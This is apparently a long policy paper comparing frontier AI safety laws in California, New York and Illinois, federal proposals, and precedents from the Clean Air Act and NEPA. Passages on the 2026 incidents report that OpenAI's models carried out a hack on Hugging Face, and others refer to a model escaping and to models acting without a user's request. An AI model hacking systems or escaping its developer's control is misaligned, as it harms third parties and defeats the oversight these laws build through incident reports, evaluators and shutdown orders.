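There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition of catastrophic risk out of California's review. Evidence can show that the computing threshold is a poor proxy for dangerous capability, but how many deaths make a catastrophe is a moral and political judgment, which a technology department is no better qualified to make than the Legislature. However, the definition also lists the kinds of conduct that count, and that list depends on what models can do. If AI that automates AI research turned out to be a major danger in its own right, no California official would be responsible for pointing out that the list omits it.

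The Office of Emergency Services can use its rulemaking power to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard, California treats meeting that standard as compliance with SB 53 and failing to meet it as a violation. A developer that doesn't follow federal guidance could therefore face a penalty in California even if the guidance carries no federal penalty.

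The definition of catastrophic risk limits this power, because the federal document must be intended to "assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". A federal rule on AI-run cyberattacks might not qualify if it was intended only to protect government networks from spying. The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state could know less about incidents than it does now. New York has a similar provision, but developers that use it must send DIGIT copies of their federal reports.

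### Finding (p) in a negligence suit

Judges can also turn statutory wording into a standard. In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. SB 53's finding (p) says that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

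Suppose someone releases a pathogen with the help of a frontier model, and the victims' families sue the developer. If the developer argues that nobody could have foreseen such an attack, the families can cite finding (p) along with finding (j), which mentions biological attacks. The findings make it harder to dismiss the danger as speculative, though they do not prove that this particular attack was foreseeable. New York's version of finding (j) leaves out the examples, so families there would have to rely on the definition of catastrophic risk, which mentions biological weapons.

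The word "proportional" recalls a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $2 million safeguard would have lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected saving was $10 million, and skipping the safeguard was careless. Finding (p) mentions the scale of the risk but not the cost of the precaution, so the families might argue that it calls for more care than Hand's test.

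The families could get more help from the act's enforceable duties than from its findings, which nobody can violate. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was designed to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. A developer that skipped a bioweapons test promised in its framework would violate the duty to follow that framework. The families would still have to show that SB 53 was designed to prevent deaths as well as to inform the public.

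Both sides can use finding (p) on that point. In it, the Legislature says it intends "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers' care. The company can read "but" to mean that the Legislature is handling transparency and leaving safety to the companies. New York's version has "and", which makes this reading slightly harder. A case is unlikely to depend on this one word, but lawyers could argue over it.

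The company could also point to SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers. After that bill was vetoed, the Legislature mentioned due care only in a finding in SB 53, which looks deliberate. The families have a good answer, because SB 53 preserves duties under other laws, and the ordinary duty to avoid negligence existed before it. But that answer makes the finding less important, since it would only support a duty the families could rely on without it.

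New York's act creates no private right to sue over violations, though it too preserves existing remedies. New York courts generally treat a violation of an agency's rule as evidence of negligence that a jury can weigh. If DIGIT wrote a specific rule on how companies must report near misses, and a company hid one before a similar failure killed people, the rule would probably help the victims' families more than the finding about due care would.

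## Whether later statutes became stronger or weaker

Legislators in New York, Illinois and Congress have copied California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, but they have been much less consistent about what companies must do about the risk. Between 2024 and March 2026, California and New York dropped bans on releasing dangerous models and requirements for outside audits. Illinois then brought audits back, and newer proposals in Congress and California would go further.

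The table lists the main state bills in order. The second penalty figure, where there is one, is for repeat violations.

| Bill | Harm that counts | Limit on release | Outside audit | Deadline to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
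| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Every year | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage | None | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million |
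| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | None | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | None | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1, introduced in December 2026 | Uses SB 53's term | Risk assessment before release; emergency orders | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | No figure in the sponsor's summary |

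### How California arrived at SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, explains that before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and withhold it from release if the risk was unreasonable. After a disaster or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the model's deletion. The committee called the risk assessments and the release ban "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry.

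SB 1047 defined critical harm more loosely than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. It didn't specify how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". It allowed damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be added up across several related incidents, and a final clause covered other grave harms of similar severity. If a model had attacked ten power companies and done $60 million of damage to each, the $600 million total could have met SB 1047's threshold. It would fall short of SB 53's threshold even if a court treated the attacks as a single incident.

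In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom complained that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security" because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Critics now say much the same about SB 53, which he signed a year later. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which is hard to reconcile with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

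The veto affected legislators outside California too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in July that several state efforts had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 was still a bill then, so its passage cannot have caused the shift.

SB 53 then lost much of its own force in the two months before it passed.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | As enacted |
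|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Safety incidents | More kinds counted without any harm | Most kinds count only after harm |
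| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The privacy committee had already approved a stronger version by 10 votes to 0, so the sponsors did not need these cuts to win its votes. According to the committee, the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, still opposed the bill after the cuts, while Anthropic supported it.

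The limit on what counts as a safety incident mattered most. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever certain events, including a model acting without a user's request, "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53's drafters dropped most of that idea in September 2025, and the remaining reporting requirement did not cover the Hugging Face hack ten months later.

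### New York drops its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California enacted SB 53, and the New York bill was much stricter. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares the original with the version she signed on March 27, 2026. The amended version removes the release ban, the audit and the whole section protecting employees and contractors who report dangers. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent, and replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and the safety protocol with California's frontier AI framework.

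The amendments also changed which companies face the fullest duties. The original act covered a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million altogether. The amended act uses revenue instead. A company that had spent $300 million of its investors' money on computing but had sales of only $40 million would have needed an audit and a safety protocol under the original act. Under the amended act, it would need only to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

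Yet the amendments broadened the definition of the danger. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that they also removed demanding causation conditions, including that the harm be one the developer could not reasonably have prevented. California had likewise halved its casualty threshold while cutting the duties it imposed.

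Legislators can make the language more alarming with very little political resistance once they have weakened the duties, which explains this pattern. If a law bans the release of any model that could kill 50 people, a company has good reason to fight for a threshold of 100, because the difference could decide whether it can sell its product. If the law just asks the company to describe how it approaches such risks, the lower threshold might only add a few paragraphs to that description. A broad definition is therefore not a sign of a strong law.

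New York's amended act is far weaker than the one the legislature first passed, but in most respects a little stronger than California's SB 53. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes one has happened, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must register, name their main owners and pay toward the cost of oversight, and the state's new AI office can write rules.

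### Illinois adds an auditor

By the spring of 2026, the push for new AI safety laws seemed likely to pause. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes AI safety advocates as ready to take a year off from big political fights and focus on implementing California's law, SB 53. Critics of SB 53 had worried about this kind of pause.

Illinois restored a requirement that had not survived in either earlier law, a yearly audit by an outside party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, its list of dangerous conduct and its ten topics for a framework. Legislators announced the bill, SB 315, on May 13, and the state Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation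 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read documents that the public sees only with redactions. It then reports whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

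The Illinois law fixes a weakness in California's, under which no official has authority to check a company's redactions. In Illinois the auditor can see what the company has redacted, though state officials can ask only for the redacted report.

The audit still checks compliance rather than safety, so a vague framework is as much of a problem in Illinois as in California. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. But a frank report could help the Attorney General, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the act.

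During the debate, opponents used the other states' laws to argue against the audit. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups, said the audit violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". He also called it an expensive burden on startups, which is a weak objection because the duty starts at $500 million in revenue. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, made a better objection when he said he saw nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. The sponsors added qualifications for auditors.

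Kudon's argument about uniformity clearly shows how an earlier law's duties can be used to argue against a later one. The argument failed, but it may have more success in a state where the vote is close. Some large companies also wanted uniform laws but saw that as a reason to support the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, and OpenAI has called the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism", meaning that the states create a national standard without Congress.

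The Illinois audit requirement may in practice cover models everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard. It also notes that Illinois, like California, lets companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, but Illinois adds the unusual condition that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous. Congress could still override the Illinois law.

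### What Congress might trade

Federal proposals since June 2026 would mostly impose stronger duties than SB 53, but would take power from the states in return.

| Proposal | Duties beyond SB 53 | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026 | Outside audits twice a year; penalties of up to $1 million a day | No state regulation of AI development for three years |
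| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | Independent audits | Uniform national standards, meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks; government power to block some releases | Would override state AI laws |

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its penalties would accrue daily, so a company that broke the rules for 60 days could owe $60 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53 if a court counted a single violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft's audits would cover OpenAI,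 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling".

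Whether the trade is good depends on what the states would otherwise do in the three years. If they would only pass more copies of SB 53, the country would gain audits and lose little. But if California would require safety tests before companies use a model internally, the draft would probably block that law as a regulation of development. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a federal minimum and letting states go beyond it, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want.

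The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) adds that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. The June draft already contained the audits before OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were behind the Hugging Face hack, although the timing made the bill look like a response to that admission.

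The Senate draft goes furthest. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate Republican leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers and a government power to block the release of models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. These proposals closely resemble the ideas that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

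In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the Senate version, the government could apparently stop a release first and leave the company to sue. During a two-month court case, the model would stay off the market under the Senate version but could be on sale under Anthropic's. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

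Americans for Responsible Innovation feared in 2025 that Congress would copy SB 53. These proposals are stronger than SB 53, but they could still prevent states from writing better laws.

### California tries again

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to amend SB 53. It would bring back most of what California cut in 2025, often in a stronger form.

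Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) summarizes changes that would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover events like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

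Large developers would also have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. This improves on the Illinois audit because a company could not choose an agreeable evaluator. It would also put evaluators inside the company throughout the year, whereas an auditor might arrive months after a problem. But the state would need to find enough qualified people. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

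Under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. At present, the office can receive a report that a model has escaped, but SB 53 gives it no power to make the company do anything. With the new power, it could perhaps order the company to disconnect the model. This is narrower than SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, because the order would come after something had gone wrong.

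AB 1 would also define a large developer by its spending on research and development, with a threshold of $100 million a year. That would cover startups with high research spending but little revenue, to which SB 53's penalties don't apply. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

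State senators announced their own package the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes safety standards, plans for emergency shutdowns and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1 could look like the moderate option next to a moratorium, as SB 53 did next to SB 1047.

### What would have passed without SB 53?

New York offers the best evidence that SB 53 displaced something stronger. Its legislature had passed a release ban and an audit requirement before California enacted SB 53. California's milder law gave Governor Hochul a finished text to propose as a replacement, and she could argue with some justification that matching laws would be easier to follow. New York then adopted California's wording and dropped the ban and the audit requirement.

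But SB 53 may have determined what replaced the original act without being the reason Hochul wanted to replace it. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024, when there was no milder state law to copy. The White House was also pressing states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an executive order directed legal challenges and funding restrictions at state AI laws the White House considered excessive. Without SB 53, Hochul might have negotiated her own compromise or vetoed the bill.

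Suppose the amended act is worth a fifth as much as the original, and that without SB 53 Hochul could only have signed the original or vetoed it. New York would then have been better off without SB 53 only if the chance of her signing was above 20%. It might have been, since the legislature had already passed the bill. If the amended act is worth half as much as the original, the chance would have to be above 50%, which seems too high for a governor with serious objections. If she could also have negotiated a compromise of her own, the comparison would have to include it, and it could have been stronger or weaker than California's law.

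Illinois is the best evidence that later statutes became stronger. Legislators there took SB 53's text and, within a few weeks of announcing their bill, added the audit that California had removed. Because most of the definitions were already settled, they could spend more time on the audit, the one large new duty. Drafting a whole law and negotiating it with the companies would probably have taken much longer.

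Supporters of SB 53 also hoped that companies' disclosures would become evidence for stronger laws, and something like this happened in Illinois. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. But companies were already publishing such evaluations before SB 53 required them, so Wisor might have been able to give similar testimony without the law.

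In California, too, some legislators wanted stronger rules before any of the summer's hacks became public. *SB 813* (2026), which would have created a state commission on AI safety standards, had already passed the Senate 31 to 7 by the time of the privacy committee's July 1 analysis. The committee took up the bill nine months after SB 53 became law, which suggests that SB 53 had not ended the Legislature's interest in going further.

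The advocates do not seem to have relaxed for long either. Encode sponsored a strong bill (SB 1047), then accepted and sponsored a weak one (SB 53), and two years later is sponsoring another strong one (AB 1), so it probably has not mistaken recognition for success. The Secure AI Project also sponsored SB 53 and is sponsoring AB 1.

No state that followed California has enacted a clearly weaker law, although New York left out whistleblower protection. This fits with SB 53 having set a minimum, but it does not show that later laws would have been weaker without SB 53, because the states that followed were among those most willing to regulate AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which may eventually provide a better test.

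### What the hacks explain

The dates help to separate the effect of the 2026 incidents from the effect of catastrophic-risk language. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May and the Great American AI Act included audits in June, both before Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, so the hacks cannot explain the return of audits.

News about what models could do is a more likely explanation. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public, and Illinois legislators had that warning in mind when they debated SB 315. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic must have helped as well. SB 53's language cannot be the main reason for the difference, because it had been available since September 2025 and New York had used it to pass a weaker law only two months before Illinois used it to pass a stronger one.

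The hacks explain much of AB 1. Bauer-Kahan names the Hugging Face attack in her summary and complains that the public learned of such incidents mainly because companies volunteered the information. The bill's wider definition of an incident and much shorter deadlines directly address that complaint. Audits and shutdown powers were already in SB 1047, but the hacks gave supporters of these measures a much better moment to propose them again, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

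SB 53 still affected how legislators reacted. Because California had a reporting rule, an official had to explain at a public hearing why one of the most serious AI incidents so far did not meet it. Legislators could then see a particular defect and draft an amendment to fix it. Without the rule, they would have had only a general worry about AI companies and a vetoed bill from 2024. A weak law can help bring about a stronger one when an incident publicly exposes its defects, ideally an incident that hurts nobody.

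The Illinois and New York laws have the same defect because they copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois act, which Governor Pritzker signed three days before OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face, repeats the definition word for word. If California passes AB 1, a developer whose model escapes without injuring anyone could have to report it to California within a day but not to New York or Illinois, unless those states amend their laws or New York's AI office fills the gap with a rule.

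The American Enterprise Institute sees mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Events since 2025 broadly fit that view, as stronger proposals have followed the disclosure laws fairly quickly. But the state's confidential reports seem to have contributed nothing to those proposals so far. Legislators have relied on company announcements, news coverage and advocates' warnings, most of which would have existed without the disclosure laws.

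It is also too early to count AB 1 as a success for SB 53. Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign it, and Congress could override it first. AB 1 could be weakened before it passes, as SB 53 was when it lost its audit requirement and $10 million penalty between July and September 2025.

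## Earlier statutes that named a danger first

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether its language will lead to stronger duties. Congress began naming environmental dangers in law more than fifty years ago, so there is a long record of how agencies and courts applied that language. The wording of the Clean Air Act of 1970 produced very few rules on toxic chemicals for twenty years, but it also led to the main federal limits on greenhouse gases.

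### Seven chemicals in twenty years

Section 112 of the Act covered hazardous air pollutants, meaning those that contribute to deaths or serious illness and have no general air quality standard. Graham describes a two-step process in which the EPA first listed a substance, then had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety", and the section did not expressly allow the agency to consider costs. If the EPA missed a deadline, any citizen could sue.

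This looks much stronger than anything in SB 53. But the deadlines started only when the EPA listed a substance, and Congress left listing to the agency's judgment. The Senate's version would have banned all emissions of a listed pollutant unless the EPA could show that a particular exception was safe, so industry would have needed the agency to act. After House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban, industry benefited whenever the agency did nothing.

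| Period | What the EPA did under section 112 |
|---|---|
| 1970–1976 | Listed and regulated asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride |
| 1977–January 1981 | Listed benzene, arsenic and radioactive pollutants; proposed limits for benzene only; finished none |
| March 1981–spring 1983 | Listed, proposed and finished nothing |

By 1990 the EPA had regulated seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. The agency had many other candidates. In the early 1980s it was studying 37 priority pollutants, and estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

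Environmental groups had to fight for much of what the EPA did. The agency finished its first three standards only after the Environmental Defense Fund got a court order. In 1977 Congress gave the agency a year to decide whether cadmium and two other kinds of pollutant were hazardous, and two years to decide on radioactive pollutants. Under President Carter, the EPA never made a formal decision on cadmium.

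The legal scholar John Dwyer explained in his 1990 article on symbolic legislation that the law required more than anyone was prepared to carry out. The EPA held that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk. If that is right, the only limit with an ample margin of safety is zero, which would close a great many factories. On a literal reading, listing a common industrial chemical would have started a one-year countdown to shutting down an industry, so it was much easier for officials to leave the chemical off the list.

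When the EPA did list a carcinogen, it avoided the literal reading. It rejected a limit of zero for vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastics, partly because the available substitutes lacked useful properties such as being nonflammable. It required the best available pollution controls instead. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in a settlement the agency apparently accepted zero as a goal, but by 1985 it had not tightened the standard.

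Dwyer thought the promise of perfect safety also polarized the debate. Environmental groups could insist on what the statute said, while companies could warn of ruin, so neither side had much reason to discuss how much risk people should accept. In 1987, 17 years after the section was enacted, a federal appeals court made the law more workable by ruling that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

### A disaster, a disclosure law and a list

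In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Reitze's *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution* recounts that a later chemical release in West Virginia drew attention to the problem in the United States. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which made factories report their toxic emissions to the EPA.

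The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in a single year. Supporters of a stricter Clean Air Act cited that number, and Congress rewrote section 112 the following year. This is probably the best historical precedent for what SB 53's supporters hope will happen, since a law that required only information helped to produce a law that required action. However, the 1986 law made the reports public, so a newspaper could print how much of each chemical a local factory had released. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so legislators cannot use unpublished figures from them to argue for a stricter law.

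The 1990 law named 189 pollutants in the statute instead of leaving the choice to the EPA. It also changed the standard, requiring plants first to match the cleaner plants in their industry and leaving the EPA to deal with any remaining danger to health later. The headings of the new text, reproduced in *Clean Air Act Title I Section 112*, follow the same order, with the list of pollutants, emission standards and a schedule coming before a standard to protect health.

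For existing plants in a large industry, the minimum standard was the average emissions of the best-performing 12 percent. If an industry had 100 plants and the 12 cleanest released an average of 5 tons of a solvent a year, the other 88 would have to cut theirs to about 5 tons. An engineer can work that out without deciding how many cancer deaths are acceptable, the question that had stalled the EPA for twenty years.

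*The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written 16 years after section 112 became law, already describes environmentalists as seeking a longer list of chemicals in return for accepting technology-based standards. Graham had wanted Congress to relax the deadlines and let the EPA weigh costs against benefits. He called the bills that would list chemicals automatically "crude", but automatic listing worked better than he expected.

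The EPA still fell behind after the rewrite. The new schedule gave the agency ten years to cover every major industrial category. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under Section 112* (1994) describes the agency and industry scrambling, four years after the rewrite, to keep up with this "rigid schedule". Earthjustice's *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* complained in 2002 that the agency had finished only about half. Judge Paul Friedman noted in a 2006 ruling that the EPA did not deny missing deadlines for certain pollutants.

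But missing a deadline now had consequences for industry. If the EPA was more than 18 months late with a standard, each plant had to apply for its own limit from the officials who issued its permit. Most companies preferred one national rule to arguing with a state office plant by plant, so many had a reason to want the EPA to finish. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner later counted 90 air toxics rules, only 8 percent of which courts had reviewed. A rule can cover several chemicals in one industry, so the 90 rules are not directly comparable with the earlier seven substances, but the pace had clearly increased.

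### A definition broad enough for carbon dioxide

The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as roughly any substance that people put into the outside air. Very few members of Congress were probably thinking about carbon dioxide in 1970. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003, saying it lacked the authority.

Twelve states and several environmental groups sued. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled for the EPA by two votes to one. Giovinazzo wrote his defense of symbolic statutes the next year, while that ruling still stood. He considered the EPA's refusal to regulate carbon dioxide exactly the sort of "foot-dragging" that Congress had tried to prevent by overstating the Act's goals.

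In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by five votes to four and held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant. It did not order the EPA to regulate them, but it required the agency to justify any refusal with reasons based on the statute.

In 1977 Congress changed several parts of the Act, including section 112 and the section on new cars, to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause harm, so that the EPA would not have to wait for proof. The phrase did little to speed up the listing of toxic chemicals, but thirty years later it helped to oblige the agency to consider climate change. The main difference is that section 112 attached the phrase to a duty nobody could perform, while the section on cars let the EPA consider cost and allow time to develop the technology.

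In December 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it issued limits for cars in 2010. Its later rules did less well in court, partly because of numbers that Congress had written into the Clean Air Act. One permit program covered anything that emitted 250 tons of a pollutant a year. That threshold was sensible for sulfur dioxide but unworkable for carbon dioxide, because it would have covered large apartment buildings. The EPA tried to use a much higher threshold, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute. California's agencies would face the same problem if the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion turned out to suit AI badly.

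The Court also blocked the EPA's 2015 plan for power plants before it took effect, and in 2022 it ruled that the agency lacked the authority to make the electricity industry shift from coal to other sources. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2009 finding along with its greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks, arguing that the Act does not authorize rules aimed at global climate change. States, health groups and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

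Congress has never set general limits on carbon dioxide, though it passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022. Schmalensee and Stavins (2018), in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, concluded that partisan division had made it impossible to amend the Act to deal with climate change. In 2015 both houses voted to disapprove the EPA's rules for power plants, but President Obama vetoed the resolutions. Federal limits on carbon dioxide were therefore introduced and later removed without new legislation, and a future president could try to restore them unless the courts rule that the Act does not allow it.

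This depended heavily on the EPA, which already had the power to write binding rules for any air pollutant that met the Act's tests. California has no agency with comparable power over AI that could later put SB 53's language to use. New York's AI office can adopt rules as needed, so a broad phrase in the RAISE Act has a better chance of becoming a duty without another legislative vote.

### The declaration and the paperwork

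President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. Its first part declares a national policy of "productive and enjoyable harmony" between people and their environment. Its second part requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a power plant.

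The law did not specify who could enforce this, or whether anyone could. Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay, used a general statute that lets people challenge agency decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff would write an environmental report, but the Commission had told its licensing boards that they need not consider the report, or any environmental question, unless someone raised the issue at a hearing.

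In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this made a mockery of the Act. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that Congress had not intended NEPA to be a "paper tiger". The commission had to rewrite its procedures, which held up nuclear licensing across the country for more than a year. A dull procedural duty had become a serious obstacle to federal projects in about 19 months, without a disaster to speed up the change.

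The declaration did not become binding in the same way. Judge Wright had left open the possibility that a court could overturn a decision for giving too little weight to the environment. The Supreme Court largely ruled that out in 1980, and in a 1989 case about a ski resort it explained that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can find that a dam will wipe out a local fish population, document that properly, and still build the dam if no other law prevents it.

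SB 53 also requires people to describe a danger without requiring them to avoid it, and in that respect it most resembles NEPA. But a court that finds a NEPA statement inadequate can stop the project until the agency fixes the statement. The developer in the earlier example would lose $20 million in sales if it delayed a launch by a week. If a court could hold back the model for four weeks because the company's framework was incomplete, the delay would cost $80 million, which is 80 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

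A duty like that also leads people to write very long documents. For a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah, federal officials produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages, and opponents still persuaded an appeals court that it left out too much about oil drilling and refining. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railway and told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail is enough. Congress had already limited full statements in 2023, generally to 150 pages and two years. The White House office that had issued government-wide NEPA rules since 1978 withdrew them in 2025.

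The environmental damage that NEPA prevented is hard to measure because nobody records the projects that officials dropped or redesigned. Lawsuits under NEPA also delayed some projects that were good for the environment. An AI law with the same remedy would have similar problems, and a rival company could well be the first to sue.

### A law about human extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses far more dramatic language than SB 53. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back "human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The Act's examples of threats include nuclear war, supervolcanoes and the use and development of "emerging technologies". The Act places no duties on developers of these technologies.

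The Act gives its work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who had to do the following:

- send Congress an assessment of these risks within a year, and another every ten years;
- add a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans;
- test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding it;
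- report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

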